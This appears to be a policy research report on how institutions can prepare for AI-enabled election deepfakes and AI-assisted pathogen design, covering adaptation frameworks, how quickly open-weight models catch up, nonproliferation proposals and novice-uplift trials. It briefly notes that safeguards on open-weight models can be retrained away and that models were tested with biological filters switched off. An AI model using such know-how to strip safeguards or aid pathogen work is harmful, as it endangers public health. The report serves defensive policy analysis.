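# Preparing institutions for AI-enabled election manipulation and pathogen design

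## What are institutions being asked to prepare for?

General-purpose AI systems can write text, produce images, audio and video, and answer technical questions as well as a trained expert in many subjects. Governments, AI companies and public agencies are planning for two harmful uses of these abilities. The first is election manipulation, in which someone uses AI to mislead voters, for example with a fake recording of a candidate or a false notice about where to vote. The second is pathogen design, in which someone uses AI to help create a disease-causing microbe or make a known one more dangerous. Political deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video of things that did not happen) already circulate at election time. The concern about pathogens rests largely on tests of AI models. Several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that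 the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies.

Several groups called for preparation against AI-enabled biological threats in 2026. In January, the research institute RAND and the organisation Helena brought 22 AI researchers, biosecurity experts and industry leaders to Washington to draft countermeasures, which Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US expert panel, met on the subject on June 4 and then made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its national plan, according to its *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense*. Also on June 4, OpenAI,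 which had launched its own model for biological research two months earlier, published an action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). On elections, many of the requests are addressed to social media platforms. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wants them to renew the election-safety commitments they made in 2024, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

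### Hosted and open-weight models

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and can apply them to many kinds of task. During training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections between its many small processing units when it makes mistakes. The strengths of these connections are called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations do it. A product such as ChatGPT combines one or more models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Biological design tools are a separate family, trained on biological data to predict or propose molecules or genetic sequences.

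A developer's options for limiting misuse depend on who holds the model's weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can monitor requests, block some of them, close accounts, and fix a flaw for every user at once. Anybody can download an open-weight model. Researchers can inspect it, hospitals can run it without sending patient data to an outside company, and people with little money can adapt it to languages that the big developers neglect. But users can also remove its safeguards by retraining it, and the developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. A download site can remove its copy, which stops casual users, but determined ones can find the model elsewhere.

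Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can use it to prepare.

### From a new capability to a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to the damage it causes into five steps, which helps to sort the many kinds of preparation. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends personalised emails to trick a company's staff.

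1. Development: someone builds a system that has the capability.
2. Diffusion: the capability becomes available to various users.
3. Use: somebody uses the system in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident. Here, the criminal has it write the emails.
4. Initial harm: the first stage of the plan succeeds, and the criminal gets into the company's files.
5. Impact: further damage follows. If the company makes weapons, the criminal might sell the files to a foreign state, which copies a design.

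Capability-modifying measures act on the first two steps. A developer can choose not to build a system with a dangerous ability, or train a system to refuse certain requests. It can also release a system to a small group first, offer it only as a hosted service, or cut off customers who break the rules.

Adaptation starts from the outcome of those two steps and changes other parts of society to reduce the expected harm from a capability that people already have. It comes in three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more expensive before it happens; the company can keep its employees' contact details private, for example. Defence is meant to make the emails fail once they arrive, through staff training and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a break-in, for instance if the company has already stored some misleading documents among the real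 ones.

Bernardi and colleagues class punishment as avoidance rather than remedy. Although punishment comes after the harm, the prospect of it deters people beforehand.

The idea is familiar from older risks. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road deaths, which rose with the number of cars in the twentieth century until around 1970. They then began to fall, even as car numbers kept growing, because of seatbelts, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. Governments facing climate change both cut emissions and build flood defences.

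Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for not relying solely on keeping dangerous capabilities away from people. Training gets cheaper, so the number of developers to supervise keeps growing. Safeguards fail and models leak, as Meta's Llama did online a week after the company had offered it to researchers on request. Restrictions also block legitimate uses, since a filter that blocks questions about virology blocks them for students and vaccine researchers too. Bernardi and colleagues still consider capability modification crucial and warn against reading their paper as a case for dropping such measures. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, likewise argues that preparation should reinforce the governance of models, not replace it.

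Others are more sceptical of access limits. Toner accepts delays that lengthen the buffer but thinks that a lasting ban on the spread of a given capability would become ever more invasive and still fail. She concedes, however, that very fast AI progress could bring several threats at once and leave too little time. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argue that if restriction gains only a few months, the urgent job is to build up society's defences. They concede that this needs many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, and that the US federal government has a poor record of doing so. The dispute is therefore about how long access limits can hold and whether institutions would use the time.

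Funding is one indication of whether institutions will prepare, and so far it is modest. The benefits of preparation are spread across society, so any single organisation has little reason to pay for it. Bengio and colleagues cite seed grants from the UK's AI Security Institute worth up to £4 million in total, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that also covers other causes.

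### The two threats in one scheme

Bernardi and colleagues apply their scheme to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but not to pathogens. The pathogen column below therefore combines proposals from Toner, from Bengio and colleagues, and from *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the findings of a Harvard project. These sources do not sort their proposals into avoidance, defence and remedy, so the placement here follows Bernardi and colleagues' definitions.

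| Point in the chain | Election manipulation | Pathogen design |
|---|---|---|
| Capability modification | Make AI output easier to identify as such | Restrict hazardous biological knowledge in models, or access to it |
| Avoidance | Criminalise interference; require proof that a human is behind a social media account | Screen orders for synthetic DNA and the customers who place them; improve the ability to trace an attack to its source |
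| *Use* | *Someone makes synthetic media to mislead voters* | *Someone uses AI to help create a dangerous pathogen* |
| Defence | Public awareness campaigns; provenance data, which record a file's origin and edits; detection tools | Early detection of outbreaks; stockpiles of protective equipment |
| *Initial harm* | *Voters hold false beliefs about the election* | *An outbreak takes hold* |
| Remedy | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a rerun of the vote | Rapid production of vaccines and treatments |
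| *Impact* | *A result that departs from the voters' will; distrust; instability* | *Mass illness and death; social and economic disruption* |

Some of these measures could be classified differently. If the initial harm is the first infection rather than an established outbreak, early detection becomes a remedy. A vaccine protects people the disease has not reached and limits damage in populations where it is already spreading, so it belongs in both categories. Bernardi and colleagues allow for this, noting that a real case has many causal steps, which can be mapped onto the chain in several valid ways.

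The documents also differ in what they mean by "adaptation". Bengio and colleagues sort measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to it. They list DNA screening under "resist", quarantine and early detection under "absorb", and stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics under "recover". They reserve "adapt" for lasting changes that leave society less vulnerable to the next shock, such as stronger international rules on biosecurity. As Bernardi and colleagues use the term, nearly all of these measures would count as adaptation.

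A measure's inclusion in the table is not evidence that it works. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as an aid to brainstorming and take no position on their merits. Toner, who says she is no expert in biosecurity, calls her list a sketch. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most such measures perform against AI-related threats, and they draw their own examples from precedents that did not involve AI. For example, the paper cites election reruns in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia, but the German case was a partial repeat of a 2021 vote and the Malawian one took place in 2020, before today's image and voice generators. These reruns show that a state can hold an election again, but not that a court could tell whether deepfakes had swung one.

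### Why the two threats make different work

Elections are scheduled, so officials, platforms and courts know roughly when manipulation is likely. After each vote, they can review what happened and change their methods before the next. This suits adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues describe as a repeating cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, implementing them and measuring the results.

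Much of the suspect activity is lawful, and a good part of it deceives nobody. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of political deepfakes and finds that deceptive ones are only a fraction of those in circulation, even during election periods. An earlier count, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, covered recorded uses of AI in the 2024 elections and classed half of them as not deceptive. Satire and openly labelled campaign material can use the same tools as a fraud. Most US state laws on political deepfakes therefore require disclosure and leave the content itself legal, as The American Prospect notes. California went further, but a federal judge suspended one of its laws because it restricted speech, according to the R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes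 Targeting Election Process*. In the United States, at least, institutions thus have little room for avoidance and more reason to focus on defence and remedy. The initial harm is also hard to observe, because it consists of what voters believe.

Biological attacks would be rare, so health agencies cannot rely on learning from a series of them, and the first failure might be irreparable. A 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, summarised in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, finds that four of five differences between attackers and defenders in biology favour the attacker. Richard Moulange describes them in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*. Pathogens spread by themselves, while every dose of vaccine has to be manufactured and delivered. Attacking costs far less than protecting a population. An attacker needs only one pathogen, but defenders have to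 consider more than 1,500 known to infect humans, plus any that might be engineered. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and with a disease of pandemic potential they may need to succeed only once.

Because that list is so broad, many proposals favour defences that do not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* prioritises such "pathogen-agnostic" work, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to expand wastewater monitoring and genetic sequencing that can detect unfamiliar organisms. National preparation is not enough, however, because outbreaks cross borders and countries differ widely in their readiness. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* ranks this uneven readiness among the biggest weaknesses in global biosecurity.

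The fifth difference favours the defenders. They have more money and better facilities, and they can mostly work in the open, while an attacker has to acquire knowledge and materials in secret. Kapoor and Narayanan build on this point, arguing that information alone does not make a biological weapon. An attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and institutions can act on those whether or not AI supplied the information. A false video can reach its audience without any comparable bottleneck. Synthetic DNA gets so much attention because it is one of the materials an attacker might need. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, calls it an outstanding chokepoint for governance. Screening protects only if it covers the suppliers an attacker might use, but the new US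 policy applies only to federally funded science. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close the gap.

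## How long do dangerous capabilities stay in few hands?

Stockpiles, disease surveillance and screening rules take time to set up, so their value against AI-enabled threats depends partly on how long a dangerous capability stays with the few developers who reach it first. That period gets shorter because training a model to any given level gets cheaper every year and because companies publish the weights of models that come close to the best. Publishing weights currently matters more. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best hosted ones by the newest measure of general ability, while falling costs alone would take years to bring the same ability within reach of a small group.

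### Frontier and fixed-capability targets

Toner distinguishes two kinds of target for AI policy. A frontier target is the best models at any given time, whatever they can do. A government that wants to know how fast companies are approaching human-level AI has a frontier target. A fixed-capability target is any model with a particular level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Policies against misuse mostly have fixed-capability targets, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one.

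Training the best model gets more expensive with each generation. Few organisations can afford it, and a government can find them, so Toner considers export controls on advanced chips a realistic way to restrict it. But once someone has reached a given level of capability, matching it quickly gets cheaper. She observes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. In August 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips catch up with the leading models within a year.

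Toner illustrates the problem by imagining nuclear arms control in a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors would watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

She therefore wants governments to prepare during the adaptation buffer and sees two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay its end by keeping new models private for a while. Forecasters can make it start earlier, since preparation can begin as soon as tests clearly show that a capability is coming.

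### What the falling cost looks like in money

Better algorithms are one reason for the fall in cost: developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They first placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. Then they related capability to training with a simple equation:

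*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the amount of computation used to train it, *k* is how much *C* rises for each unit increase in ln *F*, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168. To keep *C* the same, ln *F* can therefore fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. This means a model can reach the same capability with about one-sixth of the computation needed a year earlier.

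Suppose a developer spends $100 million on computation for the first model with some dangerous ability. If the computation needed falls sixfold each year and the price of computing does not change, matching it after two years would cost $100 million ÷ 6², or about $2.8 million. The estimate is very uncertain because Ho and colleagues could calculate *k* for only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series, and these gave improvements of about four, five and twenty times a year. The table shows how the cost changes with the rate of improvement.

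| Years after the first model | Fourfold yearly improvement | Sixfold (central estimate) | Twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $25 million | $17 million | $5 million |
| 2 | $6.3 million | $2.8 million | $250,000 |
| 3 | $1.6 million | $0.5 million | $12,500 |

Once Ho and colleagues allow for statistical error, the range widens to anywhere from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement. They are suspicious of the twentyfold figure but found no strong reason to drop it. They also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large models, but they lacked the data to check this.

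The amounts in the table cover only the computation for the final training run, so they leave out salaries and failed experiments. But they also leave out savings from cheaper hardware and from distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from this estimate, so a newcomer who uses distillation might pay less than the table suggests.

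### Open-weight releases end the buffer sooner

If a company trains a capable model and publishes its weights, a small group can use the model and pay only to run it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that one long run of a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that got equally far.

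*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate for general ability, dated 3 December 2026. It uses a composite test score from the firm Artificial Analysis and measures the time from the first day a public hosted model reached a given score to the day an open-weight model that matched it became available for download. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was released on 4 November and matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

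Other estimates range from three to eight months. Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months in October 2025, and later put the average since January 2026 at four. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. For hacking alone, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, and Epoch AI found one of six to seven months in October (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On 8 December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had broadly held, with Kimi matching Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model from June, in three new simulated networks.

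| Estimate | Date | Abilities tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

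These figures don't show a steady trend. AISI's range was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed, but Epoch AI's general average rose from three months to four. The lag also depends on the task. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched hosted models from four months earlier on short, separate hacking problems. On a simulated 32-step attack, it matched one from almost seven months earlier, although AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

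Headline scores may make open-weight models look closer to hosted models than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that hosted models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* says that Epoch AI's four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score with private models before they release anything. If so, a capability first exists earlier than the measured lag implies, but institutions can use the extra months only if the company warns them.

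None of these estimates measures biological skill or political persuasion directly, and AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other fields. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared models' safeguards by testing how they respond to dangerous biological questions. The most cautious model refused almost all of them, while the best-scoring open-weight model refused fewer than half. A hosted model's strict refusals therefore offer little protection once an open-weight model has the same biological ability.

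Training costs fall slowly compared with even the longest lag in the table. If they fell sixfold each year, matching a $100 million model would still cost about $64 million after three months and about $30 million after eight. It would take nearly four years for the cost to reach $100,000. So for now, the length of the buffer depends mostly on what a few well-funded companies decide to publish.

Political deepfakes already circulate, so election offices have lost some of their time to prepare and are adapting to tools the public has. If AI gains new abilities to persuade or deceive, the lag between hosted and open-weight models will matter again. But US federal elections are two years apart, so a capability that first appears in hosted models just after one election would probably reach open-weight models well before the next.

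### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that governments keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states. It argues that the threat of retaliation can restrain a great power, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can obtain. The proposed limits are modelled on those for enriched uranium, chemical precursors and biological agents.

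The first part of the plan is compute security, which means knowing where advanced AI chips are. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still there. Chips could also estimate their location by timing signals from known landmarks, and shut down if someone moved them across a border without permission.

The second part, information security, protects model weights from theft. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to be strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and disloyal employees. They consider protection against a superpower implausible, since it could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers on whom US companies depend. They worry more about deliberate publication than theft, and propose an international ban on releasing the weights of AI systems that are as capable as expert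 virologists.

The third part is safeguards on the models that people can use, such as refusals and identity checks. Hendrycks and colleagues would presume developers partly responsible when somebody uses their systems to cause great harm, so that developers have a reason to keep improving the safeguards.

Much of the argument depends on chips. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between the computation used to train a model and its performance on standard tests, and conclude that limiting chips substantially limits what rogue actors can do. This is a good argument about the most capable models, but it is weaker for a fixed level of ability, because the computation needed to reach that level keeps falling and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025)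 adds that AI has no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium. Even strict chip controls have leaked, with reports of large-scale smuggling to China. The commentary concludes that export controls give a country time before others catch up but can't permanently contain a technology.

Tracking chips and guarding servers don't help when a company chooses to publish its weights, so the plan depends heavily on the proposed ban. The ban would need China's agreement to work, because Moonshot, which develops the leading open-weight model, is Chinese, and American law can't stop it from publishing. When Moonshot released an earlier Kimi model in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

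Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the United States has cooperated with rivals before, working with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms because each side feared for its own safety. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in a long-running dialogue, Chan proposes common AI safety guidelines for the two countries. Without them, he warns, criminals could use whichever country's AI systems have the weakest restrictions, which he calls "safety arbitrage". In the same collection, Michael O'Hanlon doubts that inspectors could easily verify compliance, because laboratories and computers are less large and distinctive than nuclear facilities. Qi Haotian supports cooperation on narrow, high-risk uses but opposes broad limits on the spread of AI, which he fears would hold back poorer countries.

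The United States hasn't restricted its own companies in this way either. Mozilla, which promotes open models, says in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of leading models don't cover open ones so far.

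A ban could still delay the spread of dangerous capabilities considerably. Suppose that every organisation able to spend more than $1 million on a training run obeyed it, and that the first dangerous model cost $100 million. If the cost of matching that model fell sixfold each year, about two and a half years would pass before anyone outside the agreement could afford to do so. That delay is several times the current lag, but the estimate assumes perfect compliance and no theft or distillation.

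### Limited delay and time to adapt

Toner objects to the goal of keeping a fixed capability scarce forever, but not in principle to chip tracking, guarded weights or safeguards. She supports limited delay, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later.

The two camps may differ less in practice than their language suggests. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two, prevent theft by China, and give defenders a head start. She agrees with much of that. Some advocates also expect AI to advance so fast that restrictions would matter only briefly. However, Hendrycks and colleagues clearly seek lasting restriction, and the cost figures support Toner's objection to it for a fixed capability.

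Some people reply to Toner that a permanent lead at the frontier might be enough, because defenders could use the newest models against attackers who have only older ones. She thinks this could work in some cases, such as when a better model might find software flaws or help design a vaccine sooner. But somebody still has to install the update or manufacture the doses, so she treats a lead as one part of adaptation, not a substitute.

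Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, arguing that a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

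### A high bar for emergency powers

Governments might respond to a short buffer by seizing control of model releases. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that can make such a step extraordinary. The first is that it restricts an activity because of expected harm that nobody has yet demonstrated. The second is that it burdens people who aren't directly responsible, such as the makers of a tool that criminals misuse. The third is that it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. A measure can be extraordinary without having all three, but Kapoor and Narayanan demand stronger justification for each one it has.

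By this test, they regard voluntary evaluations before release as a fairly mild step that could give defenders time, and chip export controls as modest. They expect a serious attempt to keep capabilities scarce to go much further, with licences for new models and limits on open weights, and perhaps on hosted services too. They ask supporters to say in advance where the restrictions should end, since otherwise each new model could become a reason to extend government power again.

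Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is encryption. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that nonproliferation is brittle. If it is society's main defence, a single discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it and leave no other protection in place.

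The standard works better for election deception than for pathogens. A government can usually wait for evidence that a kind of fake video causes harm, because it can change the rules before the next vote. Waiting for an AI-enabled pandemic before acting would be reckless. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but they don't say in their essay how much evidence should be enough when the possible harm is that large.

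They also rely heavily on the history of cybersecurity, in which defenders adopted powerful tools for finding software flaws and, after a painful start, became safer. Recent evidence makes that history less reassuring. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to deliver than a browser update.

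### When the buffer is too short

Toner concedes that her strategy may fail if AI advances very fast. Even a single threat could overwhelm society if the necessary changes prove too hard. There might also be no buffer if somebody discovers a technique that makes existing open-weight models far more capable, because people who had already downloaded them could apply it at once.

The measured lags make this concession more serious. Toner wrote that open equivalents would arrive after "months or years", and the current estimates are all in months. Her biosecurity suggestions include wider disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and factories that can rapidly increase vaccine production. Governments can't build all of that in the three to eight months between a hosted model and its open equivalent. They would have to start before the capability appears, based on a forecast, or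 keep the defences in place permanently.

The ability to help novices create known pathogens may already have spread beyond a few companies. In spring 2025, Toner judged that tests had given clear enough warning of this ability, and that the buffer period before it became widely available had begun. The best open-weight models now score far higher on general tests than the hosted models of that time. General scores don't prove equal biological skill, and a novice would still face many practical obstacles. But institutions can no longer assume that only a few companies hold whatever biological ability the leading models had in early 2025.

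## How much do tests show AI adding to biological risk?

A model's knowledge of biology adds to the risk only if it lets someone do something dangerous that they couldn't have done otherwise. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people perform a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. On written tests, leading AI models now score far above virologists. But in the largest public laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the work about as rarely as novices with only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones no longer make several of the mistakes that held those novices back. Evidence about the design of new pathogens is much thinner and consists mostly of judgements by small groups of experts.

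### Knowledge tests and comparisons with experts

The simplest way to look for dangerous ability is to give a model an exam. Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced the best-known one, the Virology Capabilities Test, in 2025. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model that took the text-only part, the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which include images. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments but leave out explicitly hazardous material. A high score therefore indicates knowledge that an attacker might want, but not the ability to carry out an attack.

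In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialities, according to a post by one of the laboratory trial's organisers for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Scores have risen since. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest flagship model, compared with 21.6% for experts. The new model scored roughly three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra but did worse on some other biology tests, so SecureBio found no sudden jump in ability.

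The experts' score looks surprisingly low, and strict marking is a likely reason. On a related test about human pathogens, where SecureBio reports an expert score of 31%, the *Beam Model Technical Report* uses exact-match marking, which gives no credit for partly correct answers. The models are clearly better at this kind of exam, but the ratio of the scores doesn't mean they know three times as much virology.

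SecureBio got the 61% score by testing a version of the model with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, and left out any questions the model refused to answer. The score therefore measures the model's knowledge, not the help a member of the public could get from the finished product.

Testers also compare models with experts on open-ended questions, which are closer to the way people use a chatbot. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, found that the best models scored up to 60% above its expert baseline on such questions and were up to 90% better than experts at helping with failed experiments. These are the highest results, not averages. AISI also reports that AI-written instructions for experiments have proved feasible in a real laboratory, which makes it less likely that the models merely sound convincing. However, a beginner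 may still fail with instructions that work for someone with training.

In all of these tests, the model receives a clear question, usually from someone who knows the subject. A novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer.

### Trials with novices

To measure uplift directly, researchers compare people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. Ideally they assign people to the two groups at random, so that one group is unlikely to start with much more skill. The usual measure is a ratio:

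*uplift* = *success rate with AI* ÷ *success rate without AI*

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the success rate.

Three comparisons from the winter of 2025–26 produced very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports tests of novices on problems they could solve at a computer. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI had non-experts write plans for a difficult laboratory procedure and checked in a laboratory whether such plans would work. In all three, the comparison group had the internet but no AI.

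| Study | What the novices did | Result with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks of hands-on laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without AI | 0.79 |
| Zhang | Eight sets of computer-based problems, the longest allowing up to 13 hours | More accurate answers | 4.16 |
| AISI | Written plans for a laboratory procedure | More feasible plans | Almost 5 |

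Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and blocked AI tools on the devices of the other 76. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Over 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, participants could attempt five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them. The AI models ran without the companies' safety filters, so filtering doesn't explain the result.

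The main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with AI did so, compared with five without it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. They are therefore weak evidence that AI makes no difference.

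The trial had so little statistical power because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only 36% of the time. If AI had tripled the odds, raising completion to about 17%, the trial would still have missed the difference about a quarter of the time.

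AI appears more helpful on measures of partial progress. The group with AI had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 stages that the team recorded, a larger share of that group reached the stage. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend. The pooled estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because the team decided to pool the tasks after seeing how few people had finished.

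Zhang's 95% interval for the computer-based problems runs from 2.63 to 6.87. Its lower end is almost exactly the upper end of the laboratory estimate's range, which suggests that chance doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. Mid-2025 models probably did help novices much more with computer-based problems than with laboratory work. Zhang's novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, although those experts had only the internet. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on two new trials, including the one by Hong and colleagues, describes them as the most rigorous attempts so far to base this debate on evidence.

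### Why strong scores brought so little help in the laboratory

Part of the explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from practice and watching others and can't easily get from text. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

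People also got less help from the models than they could have. In Zhang's study, AI working alone often did better than novices using AI. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, even though much of the work involves judging by eye. It isn't clear that more use would have helped. Hong and colleagues could check this on only one task, because too few people succeeded at the others, and on that task the heaviest users did no better than the rest.

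The models' mistakes mattered more than the first analysis of the trial suggested. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the chat records and laboratory notebooks. They focused on one task that required a correct plan before any hands-on work could succeed. Of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials, only 12 finished the task. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, so poor hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked.

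| Counted as having the right plan | Finished the task | Success rate in the hands-on part |
|---|---|---|
| 56 (original analysis) | 12 | 21% |
| 29 (reanalysis) | 12 | 41% |

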